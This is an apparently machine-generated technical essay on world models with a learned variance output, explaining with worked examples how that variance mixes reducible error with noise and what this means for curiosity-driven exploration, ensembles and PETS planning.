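# World models with learned variance: how error that could be learned away is mistaken for noise

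## Curiosity, prediction error and noise that cannot be learned

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation or state of an environment from the current one and an agent's action. Robots and game-playing agents use world models to try out actions before taking them. Some world models also predict a variance, which indicates how far off the prediction is likely to be. The variance may be large because the environment is random at that point, or because the model has not yet learned something it could learn. Researchers have often taken it as a measure of randomness alone. An agent that avoids high variance in order to avoid randomness will also avoid places where the model could still improve, and will not collect the data that would have corrected it.

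### Rewarding prediction error

People use the term "world model" loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that recent papers apply it to video predictors and even to predictive structure inside large policies. The survey's own definition is narrower. It requires the model to predict what follows from the current state and an action, so generating plausible video is not enough. Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), leaves open whether the model predicts pixels, learned features, objects or rewards. The argument about noise requires only an error that can be computed by comparing the prediction with what happened.

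In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many tasks rewards are rare, or "sparse". *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) mentions a maze that gives reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must finish a long sequence of actions before it receives any. An agent that acts at random may never reach the reward, and then it has nothing to learn from.

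In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms in which the agent could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With that reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. When the researchers added an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, training typically ended with an agent that reached the goal every time.

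The intrinsic reward was the squared prediction error of a model of the environment:

r = ‖o′ − ô‖²

Here o′ is the next observation and ô is the model's prediction of it. The error tends to be large where the model has seen little, so the agent gets more reward for going to unfamiliar places. As the model trains on what the agent finds there, the error and the reward fall, and the agent can get more reward elsewhere. Burda and colleagues measured the error on features of the image because predicting raw pixels worked badly. They derived the squared error from a Gaussian probability model with the same variance everywhere, so their model could not represent one place as noisier than another.

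The same study ran agents driven by this kind of curiosity, with no external reward, in 54 environments. With one choice of features, the agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and with another in 70%. The researchers' explanation is that game designers tend to place novelty along the path to a high score, so an agent that seeks novelty also earns points. In some games the curious agent did worse than the random one.

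### The noisy TV

All of this assumes that error falls with experience. When the outcome is random, error stops falling at some point, however good the model becomes, and the agent keeps receiving reward. The standard example is the noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations that traps an agent rewarded for prediction error. A screen of white noise or a coin that the agent can flip repeatedly would have the same effect.

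The effect of noise on a curious agent depends on whether the agent can influence the noise. Hou and colleagues distinguish noise already present in the environment from noise that the agent triggers, for instance with a remote. If noise enters every observation to the same degree regardless of what the agent does, it raises all rewards by about the same amount and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, make this point about a common way of adding randomness to Atari games. That randomness does not depend on the agent's policy, so the agent cannot trap itself by its choice of actions. A screen that is always on in one room is an intermediate case, since the agent can choose to stand in front of it. With a remote control, the agent can produce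 a new surprise at any step.

Burda and colleagues built the remote-control version by putting a TV into the nine-room maze and giving the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features they tried, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. The experiment is therefore evidence that the TV severely delays learning in a single maze, but not that it permanently prevents it. Burda and colleagues reported that they had not seen the effect in their ordinary games, which is why they built an environment to produce it.

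Mavor-Parker and colleagues later pointed to an Atari game where it does occur, Bank Heist. The banks move to random positions whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back, and a curious agent learned to leave and re-enter endlessly. The noisy TV is also still useful as a test. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) added noise that depends on the agent's actions to three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Two methods that reward disagreement among several separately trained models still solved the tasks, while the methods that used a single model or none almost never succeeded once the noise was added.

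### Splitting the error into noise and reducible error

The curious agent fails to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians had already named. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or training could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who flips a coin is unsure whether it will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail is equally unsure, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

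*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that one can compute with, in which aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the outcome given the input and all other uncertainty is epistemic. What counts as noise therefore depends on the input. A die roll is random to an observer who records nothing about the throw, but in principle predictable to one who measures the die's position and every rotation. A world model's input is the current observation and the action, so anything that influences the outcome but is missing from them counts as noise.

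Take one input, and let y be the outcome, m its true mean and n its variance around that mean. Let μ be the model's prediction, and let b = m − μ be the gap between the true mean and the prediction. Since y − μ = (y − m) + b, the expected squared error is

E[(y − μ)²] = E[(y − m)²] + 2b·E[y − m] + b² = n + b²

The middle term vanishes because y − m averages to zero. This leaves the noise, n, which training cannot change, and the reducible error, b², which training can in principle reduce to zero. If the observation has many components, the same split holds for each one, and the total is the sum over components.

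Suppose a sensor in a corridor reads 17 or 23 with equal probability, so the true mean is 20 and n is 9. A half-trained model predicts 16, so b is 4 and b² is 16. The squared error is either 1 or 49, and its average is 25, which equals n + b². Now suppose a TV gives readings of 15 or 25 with equal probability, and the model already predicts the true mean of 20. Here b² is zero, n is 25 and the squared error is always 25. A curious agent gets the same average reward in both places, although the model can still improve only in the corridor. As it does, the average reward there falls towards 9, while the reward at the TV stays at 25.

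*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses a finer split into noise, bias and variance. The bias and variance terms add up to the average of b² over many training runs, each with new data and new random starting weights.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given these two terms too many meanings and should replace them with a view that starts from the decision at hand. A narrower dispute concerns the part of b² that never goes away when a network is too small to represent the true mean. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school that calls this part aleatoric, because nothing within the chosen class of models removes it, and another that does not, because a better class would. The algebra above is consistent with the second school, since b² includes the whole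 gap to the true mean, whether or not a particular network can close it.

### Why subtracting the noise is hard

Rewarding all of the error leads the agent to seek out noise. Subtracting n and rewarding only the remainder would avoid this, but the agent never observes n. Each transition gives it a single error that mixes n with the learnable part, and averaging many errors gives only the sum of the two. If the agent could return to exactly the same input many times, the spread of the outcomes around their average would reveal n without any model, but this hardly ever happens when the observations are images. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that in large environments the agent visits most states at most once.

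So the agent has to estimate the noise, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction. The corridor and the TV show what happens when it is too high:

| Place | Noise n | Reducible error b² | Reward for all error | Reward after subtracting the true noise | Reward after subtracting an estimate of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 9 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| TV | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

With the true noise, the agent goes to the corridor. With an estimate of 25 in both places, it has no reason to go to either, and the reward no longer includes the 16 units of error that the model could have learned away. If the estimate is too low, the TV still attracts the agent somewhat. An estimate that is too high probably lasts longer, because an agent with no reason to enter the corridor collects no data there, whereas an agent stuck in front of the TV collects a lot of data about it, which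 should improve the estimate.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, reward the agent with the model's current error minus a floor, which is the error the model will still make once training has converged. Plain curiosity is the special case in which the floor is zero. They acknowledge that a real network with limited capacity and training time may never reach the true mean, in which case the floor "also absorbs the epistemic error this model cannot reduce". They count this as an advantage, since the agent then spends its time on what its model can learn. That is reasonable when the network is too small to learn more, but less reassuring when the error persists because of the training method, since the floor then includes error that a different method might have removed.

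Hou and colleagues observe that most other ways of separating learnable error from noise need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data, and that noise dominates exploration until enough data has been collected. They instead reward learning progress, the fall in the model's error over training. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train the model to predict a variance, then subtract it from the prediction error.

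### Unvisited inputs and unfitted inputs

A predicted variance can mislead in two quite different situations, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. The paper on random network distillation helps to separate them. In it Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

- too few similar examples in the training data
- randomness in the outcome
- a misspecified model, which lacks necessary information or belongs to too limited a class
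- an optimisation process that fails to find the best predictor in the class

Randomness is part of n, and so is missing information under Gruber and colleagues' definition. The other sources all contribute to b², but having too few examples is different from failing to fit the examples one has.

If the agent has never visited an input, the network's variance output there has never been corrected against a prediction error. The network still produces a variance, but it extrapolates from other inputs and could be too high or too low. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that their method's noise estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, and that the reward could become less trustworthy the further the agent travels into new territory.

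Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an extreme example. There are two inputs, 0 and 1, and all the training data comes from input 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At input 1, a hidden bit fixes the label. A learner can collect a million coin flips at input 0 and still be one bit uncertain about the label at input 1, while a single observation at input 1 settles it. Young uses the example to criticize the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data removes, since whether more data removes the uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. A variance output trained only on the coin flips might well predict the same noise at input 1, where there is none.

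An unfitted input is one that the agent has visited but whose outcomes the model does not yet predict well. Training compares the variance output with real squared errors, which average n + b². Under the usual loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the best variance for a given mean prediction is the expected squared error, so in the corridor the output moves towards 25. That figure is correct as a forecast of the model's own error but 16 too high as a measure of noise. The mistake does not come from extrapolation, because the agent has data for this input. Another visit may not help, because the variance output will keep overstating the noise until training improves the mean prediction.

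Jiménez and colleagues show an unfitted region in a small regression problem. The outcome is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with variance x⁴, for x between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full cycles and the noise almost vanishes (its variance at x = 0.2 is 0.0016). A little under a fifth of the inputs fall there, so the region is thinly covered but far from empty. They trained several networks, each with a mean output and a variance output. Regularisation kept the networks from following the curve in this region, and their variance outputs were substantial even though there was almost no noise. Disagreement between the networks, the usual signal of epistemic uncertainty, stayed low there despite their failure to learn the curve. The example has one input dimension, a fixed dataset and no agent, so it shows that the mistake can occur in ordinary supervised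 learning, but not how often it occurs in a world model that trains on data its own agent collects.

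## 1994: networks that predict their own error

The networks in Jiménez and colleagues' example each had a mean output and a variance output, a design proposed in 1994 by David Nix and Andreas Weigend, then at the University of Colorado. At the time, people usually trained a network for regression (predicting a number from an input) by minimising the squared error, which moves the output towards the average outcome for each input. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, pointed out that the squared error remaining after training also gives an estimate of the noise. But this estimate is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it cannot show that outcomes are noisier for some inputs than for others.

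Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Estimating the mean and variance of the target probability distribution*, gave a network a second output that estimates the variance for each input. Their companion paper, *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, explains the training in detail. *Estimating data dispersion using neural networks* (Boyd and White, 1994) obtained variances by having a network approximate a probability density. Bishop's networks, also from 1994, combined several Gaussians, each with its own mean and variance. Nix and Weigend's network corresponds to the case of a single Gaussian.

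### The loss and its gradients

The mean output has an obvious training target, the observed outcome. The variance output has none, because nobody observes a variance. Nix and Weigend got around this with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the outputs that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible under an assumed distribution. They assumed a Gaussian. If μ and v are the network's two outputs for input x, the probability density of outcome y is

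p(y | x) = (1/√(2πv)) · exp(−(y − μ)²/(2v))

If the errors at different data points are independent, the density of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and maximising the density becomes minimising the sum. With e = y − μ, each data point contributes

−log p(y | x) = ½ log v + e²/(2v) + ½ log 2π

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The other two make up the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL. If v is the same for every input, the best μ minimises the squared error, so ordinary training is a special case.

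A larger v reduces the second term but increases the first. For an error of 3, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.50, a variance of 9 gives 1.60 and a variance of 81 gives 2.25. The loss therefore rises when the network predicts too much variance as well as too little.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, write out both gradients. For a single data point with loss L they are

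∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/v

∂L/∂v = (v − e²)/(2v²)

Training moves the predicted mean towards the observed outcome, in proportion to the error divided by the predicted variance, v. It raises v if the squared error is larger than v and lowers it if the squared error is smaller. Nix and Weigend noted that this variance update is equivalent to training a separate network with the squared errors as its targets. These squared errors include both noise and error that could be learned away.

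Nix and Weigend considered the division by v in the first gradient useful because it stops very noisy data points from dominating the fit. The division also weakens the correction of the mean wherever v is large for reasons other than noise, a problem that researchers analysed closely in 2022.

### The best variance is the whole error

Suppose the mean prediction at one input is fixed, and average the second gradient over the possible outcomes. It is zero when

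v = E[e²] = n + b²

using the earlier split of the expected squared error into noise and reducible error. The average gradient is negative below this value and positive above it, so this is the only minimum. Bishop derived a more general version, in which the best variance of each Gaussian is the average squared distance of the outcomes from that Gaussian's centre, with each outcome weighted by how likely it is to belong to that Gaussian. With one Gaussian the weights disappear. The distance is from the predicted mean, which may differ from the true one. The result also holds when the outcomes are not Gaussian, so it applies to the corridor sensor that reads only 17 or 23.

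The average gradient for the mean is −b/v, which is zero only when b is zero. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted mean is correct and the predicted variance equals the variance of the noise. This justifies reading the learned variance as noise, but only if training has succeeded. Heskes (1996), in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, described the first of Nix and Weigend's papers as assuming that there is enough data to rule out overfitting and that the network finds the correct regression. He considered both assumptions too strict for practical applications with limited data.

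When the predicted mean is off by b, the learned variance includes b². Absorbed error is reducible error included in the learned variance as if it were noise. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the variance output as absorbing all remaining prediction error and treating it as aleatoric uncertainty.

### Fitting the mean first

Nix and Weigend warned that this could go wrong early in training. Inputs with large initial errors are "erroneously discounted as being in 'high-noise' regions", and the network then learns little more about them. Inputs that happen to start with small errors get too much weight. The network often settles in a local minimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists.

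To avoid this, they divided training into three phases:

1. Split the data into halves A and B. Train only the mean on A, with the squared error, and stop when the error on B is lowest.
2. Freeze the mean. Train the variance output to predict the squared errors on B, using A to decide when to stop.
3. Split the data again. Train the whole network with the NLL on one half, and stop when the loss on the other half is lowest.

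*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) gives a small example of the local minima. There are 100 data points around 2 with noise variance 0.25, and 100 around 5 with noise variance 0.01. The model can give each group its own variance but must use one mean for both. One local minimum has a mean of about 2.1. There the best variance for the group around 5 is about 8.5, of which only 0.01 is noise and the rest is error from the badly placed mean. The other minimum has a mean close to 5 and a much lower loss. Fitting the mean first, with the squared error, gives 3.5. From there, if the variances are kept at their best values as the mean changes, the loss falls towards the better minimum. The margin is small, since from 3.3 it would fall towards the worse one. Fitting the mean first therefore makes a bad solution less likely but doesn't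 rule it out.

Sluijterman and colleagues also observe that the original paper did not test whether the first phase was necessary, and that later users often overlooked the advice. *Learning ambiguous functions by neural networks* (2013) does recommend starting the variance network later than the mean network, because the mean network's early errors do not reflect the random variation in the data. *Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models* (2026) also delays the NLL when training its variance model for electronic-structure calculations, giving it zero weight for the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and a weight of 0.1 afterwards.

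Swapping the halves in the second phase guards against the opposite mistake. The formula v = n + b² treats the prediction as fixed while the outcome varies. If the network has already fitted its mean to the same outcomes, its errors will be smaller than they would be on new data, and the variance estimate will be too low. Bishop and Qazaz (1996), in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, explain this with the simplest case. When a mean is estimated from N numbers, the expected average squared distance of those numbers from the estimate is (N − 1)/N times the true variance, or three quarters of it for four numbers. A flexible curve can pass exactly through a data point, and the estimated noise there can then fall to zero.

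Bishop and Qazaz's remedy was to average over plausible means when estimating the noise, instead of using a single mean. They trained models on each of 100 ten-point datasets and tested every model on the other 99. Their method reached an average log-likelihood of −1.38 per data point (higher is better), while maximum likelihood reached −17.1 even after they left out its most extreme failures. The remedy helps when the mean has fitted the noise, but it would not help much when the mean has failed to fit the signal, which is when absorbed error arises.

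Nix and Weigend made limited use of separate data. In the third phase, the mean and the variance train on the same half of the data, and only early stopping protects the variance from overfitting.

### Two test problems

Nix and Weigend first tried the method on a problem they had constructed, so that they knew the true mean and the true noise. The mean was sin(3x)·sin(5x) for x between 0 and π/2, and the noise variance was 0.02 + 0.25(1 − sin 5x)², which ranges from 0.02 to 1.02. The network had ten hidden units for the mean and another ten for the variance. The variance units received both the input and the outputs of the mean's hidden units. Nix and Weigend trained the network on 1,000 points and evaluated it on another 100,000:

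| Stage | Squared error, relative to the variance of the outcomes | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 | 0.593 | 0.882 |
| After phase 2 | 0.593 | 0.566 |
| After phase 3 | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and true noise | 0.563 | 0.441 |

The second phase doesn't change the predicted mean, so only the NLL improves. In the third phase the mean improves too, mostly where there is little noise. After training, 67.0% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for a Gaussian.

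This was a mild test for absorbed error, because nearly all of the squared error was noise. After the first phase, the reducible part was 0.030 out of 0.593, or about 5%. The noise formula gives an average noise variance of about 0.33, so the average reducible error was about 0.018. Nix and Weigend report that this error was spread roughly evenly over x, so in the quietest part of the range, where the noise variance is 0.02, a variance output that matched the whole error would have been nearly twice the noise variance. By the end of the third phase, the average reducible error had fallen to about 0.004.

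The second test used measurements of a laser's intensity from a time-series competition. The network predicted the next value from the past 25. The noise came from rounding the readings to whole numbers, which introduces an error of at most 0.5, so Nix and Weigend set a minimum variance of 0.25. On the evaluation data, the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 6.92, so the learned variance reached about 48. Rounding accounts for at most 0.25 of that, and the rest is the model's own error.

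Nix and Weigend explained that the variance output represents the sum of the noise and the model's misspecification. Since they knew the noise, they used the output to find where the model was poor, such as at sudden changes in the laser's oscillation. The output was less reliable as a forecast of error on these data, since only 63.1% of the evaluation errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 88.0% within two. The laser experiment shows that Nix and Weigend knew when they introduced the method that learned variance could be almost entirely reducible error.

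### Two rooms with nearly the same variance

Suppose that an agent's world model predicts one sensor reading in each of two rooms. In the noisy room, the readings vary around 0 with a variance of 1.00, and the model correctly predicts a mean of 0. In the unlearned room, they vary around 1 with a variance of only 0.01, but the model still predicts 0. The variance output has had time to reach its best value for each of these predictions:

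| | Noisy room | Unlearned room |
|---|---|---|
| Noise n | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Reducible error b² | 0 | 1.00 |
| Learned variance now | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Learned variance once the mean is correct | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The model describes the two rooms almost identically, although they are very different. In the unlearned room it gives a negative reading a probability of one half, but nearly all readings there are between 0.8 and 1.2. The average loss, excluding the constant, is 0.500 in the noisy room and 0.505 in the unlearned one. With the right mean and variance, the loss in the unlearned room would drop to −1.80. An agent that subtracts the learned variance from the squared error has no reason to enter either room, as with the corridor and the TV.

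In the noisy room, the errors are positive as often as negative, while in the unlearned room they are nearly always positive and average 1. The variance output is trained on squared errors, which lose this difference. The mean output's gradient keeps the sign of the error, so if training goes well, the mean for the unlearned room moves to 1 and the learned variance there then falls to 0.01.

Averaging the signed errors gives an estimate of b if the agent has many readings from the same input, or if the model errs in the same direction over a whole neighbourhood of inputs. It fails when the true mean oscillates rapidly and the model predicts a flat line through it. The positive and negative errors of neighbouring inputs then cancel, so the average is close to zero, just as it would be with pure noise.

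### What could tell the rooms apart

Further training can help distinguish reducible error from noise. As in the corridor, it can reduce the error in the unlearned room but not in the noisy one. A fall in error is good evidence that some of it was reducible, but a constant error is weaker evidence of noise, since the model may have stopped improving while some of its error was still reducible.

Another option is to train several models and compare their mean predictions. In the noisy room, well-trained models would all predict about 0. In the unlearned room, half might predict 0 and the other half 2. Each would then have a reducible error of 1.00, and the variance among their predictions would also be 1.00. But if they all predicted 0, that variance would be 0, even though each model would still have a reducible error of 1.00.

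In 1996, Heskes made an early attempt to remove reducible error from a learned variance. He trained 25 networks, each on a random resample of the same 50 data points, and used the variance among their predictions to estimate the model's uncertainty. He then subtracted that variance from the squared errors on points the networks had not trained on, and fitted the noise variance to what remained.

In Heskes's test, intervals meant to contain 68% of new outcomes contained 65%. With a simpler procedure, similar to Nix and Weigend's but without these corrections, they contained 58%. He attributed most of the improvement to using errors on unseen points, so the result is little evidence about whether the subtraction helps. Both estimates of the noise were still far from the truth, which he thought unsurprising with so little data. He also acknowledged that his method assumes the networks' average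 is roughly correct, whereas networks tend to smooth over a sharp peak. If all the networks smooth over the peak in the same way, their disagreement is small and the subtraction leaves most of the error in the noise estimate.

Repeated observations of the same input avoid that weakness. Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent outcomes for one input, and e₁ and e₂ the model's errors on them. Both errors contain the same b, but their noise is independent, so if the model has not trained on either outcome,

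E[e₁e₂] = b² and ½E[(y₁ − y₂)²] = n

In the noisy room the first quantity is 0 and the second is 1.00. In the unlearned room they are 1.00 and 0.01. No second model is necessary, and it does not matter why the mean is wrong.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict both outcomes in pairs of this kind, and lets it use the first when predicting the second. If the model has already learned the distribution, the first outcome gives it no useful information. If it has not, it can improve its second prediction by moving it towards the first outcome, which the paper calls cheating. In the unlearned room, a first reading of 1.1 should lead the model to predict a second reading near 1 rather than 0. The amount of cheating measures how much the model has yet to learn, and the paper proves that this measure is correct if the model cheats whenever doing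 so improves its prediction. Johnson and colleagues designed the method partly because existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty tend to be overconfident when a model underfits.

The pairs are hard to get. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which applies the same idea to regression, notes that the vast majority of datasets contain only one outcome for each input. Copying that outcome to make a pair does not help, because the two copies are perfectly correlated and the model can then estimate only the total uncertainty. Separating noise from reducible error then requires an assumption about how the data arise, for example that nearby inputs have similar means.

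An agent in a simulator might be able to collect real pairs by returning to a saved state and repeating the same action with fresh random numbers. But the saved state may include something that affects the outcome and is missing from the model's input, such as the position of an object behind a wall. Both outcomes would then share its effect, and the product of the errors would include that effect as reducible error, although the model could never predict it from its input.

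## 2017 to 2020: learned variance is read as noise and enters world models

Nix and Weigend had described the variance output as the sum of the noise and their model's own error. Kendall and Gal (2017) gave it a narrower meaning in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained deep networks to estimate the distance or object type at each pixel of a photograph, along with an uncertainty that they called aleatoric. They estimated epistemic uncertainty separately with Monte Carlo dropout, running the same image through the network 50 times with a random fifth of its units switched off each time and measuring how much the predictions varied.

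They reasoned that a single network with a variance output does not capture epistemic uncertainty, because that uncertainty is a property of the model and not of the data. But the variance output is trained on the network's own errors, which depend on both the model and the data.

### Down-weighting uncertain points

Kendall and Gal's networks output the logarithm of the variance, s = log v, instead of the variance itself. The Gaussian NLL for one data point then becomes

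L = ½ exp(−s)·e² + ½ s

An exponential is always positive, so the network can output any number and still give a valid variance. This form also makes training more numerically stable because it avoids dividing by a variance close to zero. Predicting the logarithm doesn't change what the output measures, because the gradient for s is ½(1 − e²/v), which averages to zero when v equals the expected squared error, n + b².

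In their depth experiments, Kendall and Gal used a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian because it usually gave better results. The loss is log c + |e|/c plus a constant, where e is the prediction error and c is the predicted scale. The best c is the average absolute error, which includes error from a mean prediction that is still wrong.

In both versions, high predicted uncertainty reduces the weight of the error. Kendall and Gal argued that this makes training more robust, because the network can learn to discount pixels with wrong labels.

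If the learned variance v equals the squared error e² at a point, the loss there is ½ log e² + ½. Increasing the error from 1 to 10 then adds only 2.3 to the loss, whereas it would multiply a squared-error loss by 100.

This argument is good when labels are wrong, because the network has nothing to learn from them. But the same discount applies to large errors that the network could still learn to avoid. Kendall and Gal wrote that their networks learned to attenuate "systematic noise and difficult concepts", though difficult concepts are not noise. They found high predicted uncertainty on reflective surfaces, at the edges of objects and at large distances, and noted that depth estimation from a single image commonly fails there.

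Accuracy improved modestly when the network learned an uncertainty. On Make3D, a set of photographs with depths measured by a laser scanner, the average relative error fell from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root mean square error hardly changed, from 3.92 to 3.93. Distant points contribute most to the root mean square error, so the network may have improved mainly on nearby points, where its predicted uncertainty was low.

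### Less training data and unfamiliar data

Kendall and Gal then tested whether the two uncertainties behave as their names suggest. They trained depth networks on a quarter, half or all of Make3D, and tested them on Make3D and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes:

| Training data | Test data | Root mean square error | Learned variance | Variance among dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
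| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

With more data, the variance among dropout runs fell by almost two thirds, while the learned variance stayed about the same. On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, the variance among dropout runs rose and the learned variance fell slightly. Kendall and Gal concluded that more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty and that it does not increase on unfamiliar data.

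These numbers are the paper's main experimental support for reading learned variance as noise, but they have another possible explanation. The experiment changed how much data the networks had, not how well they fitted it. The variance output trains on errors in the training images, and a large network may fit 100 images about as closely as 400. Its learned variance would then stay roughly constant even if that variance included a good deal of reducible error. With a quarter of the data, the mean squared error on the test images was more than twice as high as with all of it (33 against 15), but the learned variance barely changed. Absorbed error arises when a network fails to fit the examples it has, which Kendall and Gal did not test.

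The drop on indoor scenes is also hard to interpret. Learned variance was higher for distant objects, and indoor scenes contain fewer of them.

A parallel experiment on labelling objects contradicts the claim about unfamiliar data. For a network trained on CamVid, a set of road scenes, the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, an entropy, more than doubled from 0.111 on road scenes to 0.264 on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. The dropout measure rose almost ninefold, so it was the better detector of unfamiliar images.

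Kendall and Gal also ranked pixels by each kind of uncertainty and measured how accuracy changed as they removed the most uncertain ones. The two rankings gave very similar curves, and Kendall and Gal suggested that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, that estimate partly makes up for the missing one. This explanation fits the algebra of the NLL better than the paper's own labels for the two kinds of uncertainty do.

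Learned variance added almost no computing time, while 50 dropout runs could make a network 50 times slower. Kendall and Gal recommended it for large datasets, where they expected the data to remove most epistemic uncertainty. That expectation does not suit an exploring agent, which keeps reaching places where it has little data.

### Splitting the variance of an ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) used several separately trained networks instead of dropout. Each network output a mean and a variance and was trained with the NLL on the whole dataset. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Training each one on a random resample made the results worse. The paper recommended using five networks.

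The combined prediction gives each network equal weight. If network i predicts mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the M means, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ vᵢ + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Researchers usually read the average variance learned by an ensemble's members as aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the ensemble's total variance is ensemble disagreement, the variance among the members' mean predictions, which they usually read as epistemic uncertainty.

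Suppose five models predict means of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 for the corridor sensor from earlier, which has a true mean of 20 and a noise variance of 9. Their reducible errors are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. If each variance output has reached its best value, n + b², the learned variances are 13, 10, 9, 10 and 13. Their average is 11, the disagreement is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, and the total variance is 11 + 2 = 13.

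The usual reading would be 11 units of noise and 2 of epistemic uncertainty, but the noise is only 9. The same 2 units of reducible error appear twice, once as disagreement and once as absorbed error in the average learned variance. In general, let D be the disagreement and B the gap between the true mean and the average prediction. The models' average reducible error is B² + D, so

average learned variance = n + B² + D

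total variance = n + B² + 2D

The expected squared error of the average prediction is n + B², so the total is somewhat too high. In practice the learned variances may be smaller than this, because the networks have partly fitted the noise in their training data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted to forecast error, and learning a variance clearly helped with that. They trained five networks with the squared error to predict the year a song came out, and used only the networks' disagreement as the variance. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the test outcomes contained only 20%. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, they were about five times as large as the disagreement implied, so disagreement accounted for only about 4% of the squared error. The rest was noise or error that the networks shared, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

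Most of the improvement came from the learned variance. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the average NLL was 17.28 for five networks whose variance came only from their disagreement, 2.55 for a single network with a learned variance, and 2.41 for five such networks. But the mean predictions were sometimes less accurate. On a dataset of building energy efficiency, the root mean square error was 2.09 for five networks trained with the NLL and 1.61 for five trained with the squared error.

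### Planning with learned variance

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a method whose world model consists of five networks of this kind. Each network predicts the mean and variance of the change in a simulated robot's state from the robot's current state and action.

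To choose an action, PETS proposes many sequences of future actions and simulates each one with 20 particles, which start as copies of the current state. At each step, a network predicts a distribution for a particle's next state, and PETS draws a random sample from it. PETS averages the reward over the particles and improves the sequences. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

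In one version, each particle keeps the same network for the whole simulation. Chua and colleagues noted that this lets them split the uncertainty about a future state into two parts. The variance among particles that share a network, averaged over the networks, is aleatoric. The variance among the networks' average predictions is epistemic. They warned that an exploring agent that can't separate the two might choose actions "hoping to learn something" from randomness. But they left exploration to future work. PETS itself plans only for the task's reward, so it has no intrinsic reward for absorbed error to reduce.

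Treating reducible error as noise can still distort the plan, because noise averages out over a simulated trajectory and reducible error may not. Suppose a model underpredicts the change in a robot's position by 4 at every step and the noise variance is 9, so the learned variance is 4² + 9 = 25. PETS samples a fresh error at each step, so after ten steps its particles have a standard deviation of 5√10, or about 16. The model's real error is in the same direction each time and adds up to 40. The true average is well within the predicted spread after one step, but 2.5 standard deviations away after ten.

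Even so, learned variance was useful. Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on four simulated control tasks and ranked them by final performance, from best to worst:

1. an ensemble with learned variance
2. a single network with learned variance
3. an ensemble without it
4. a single network without it

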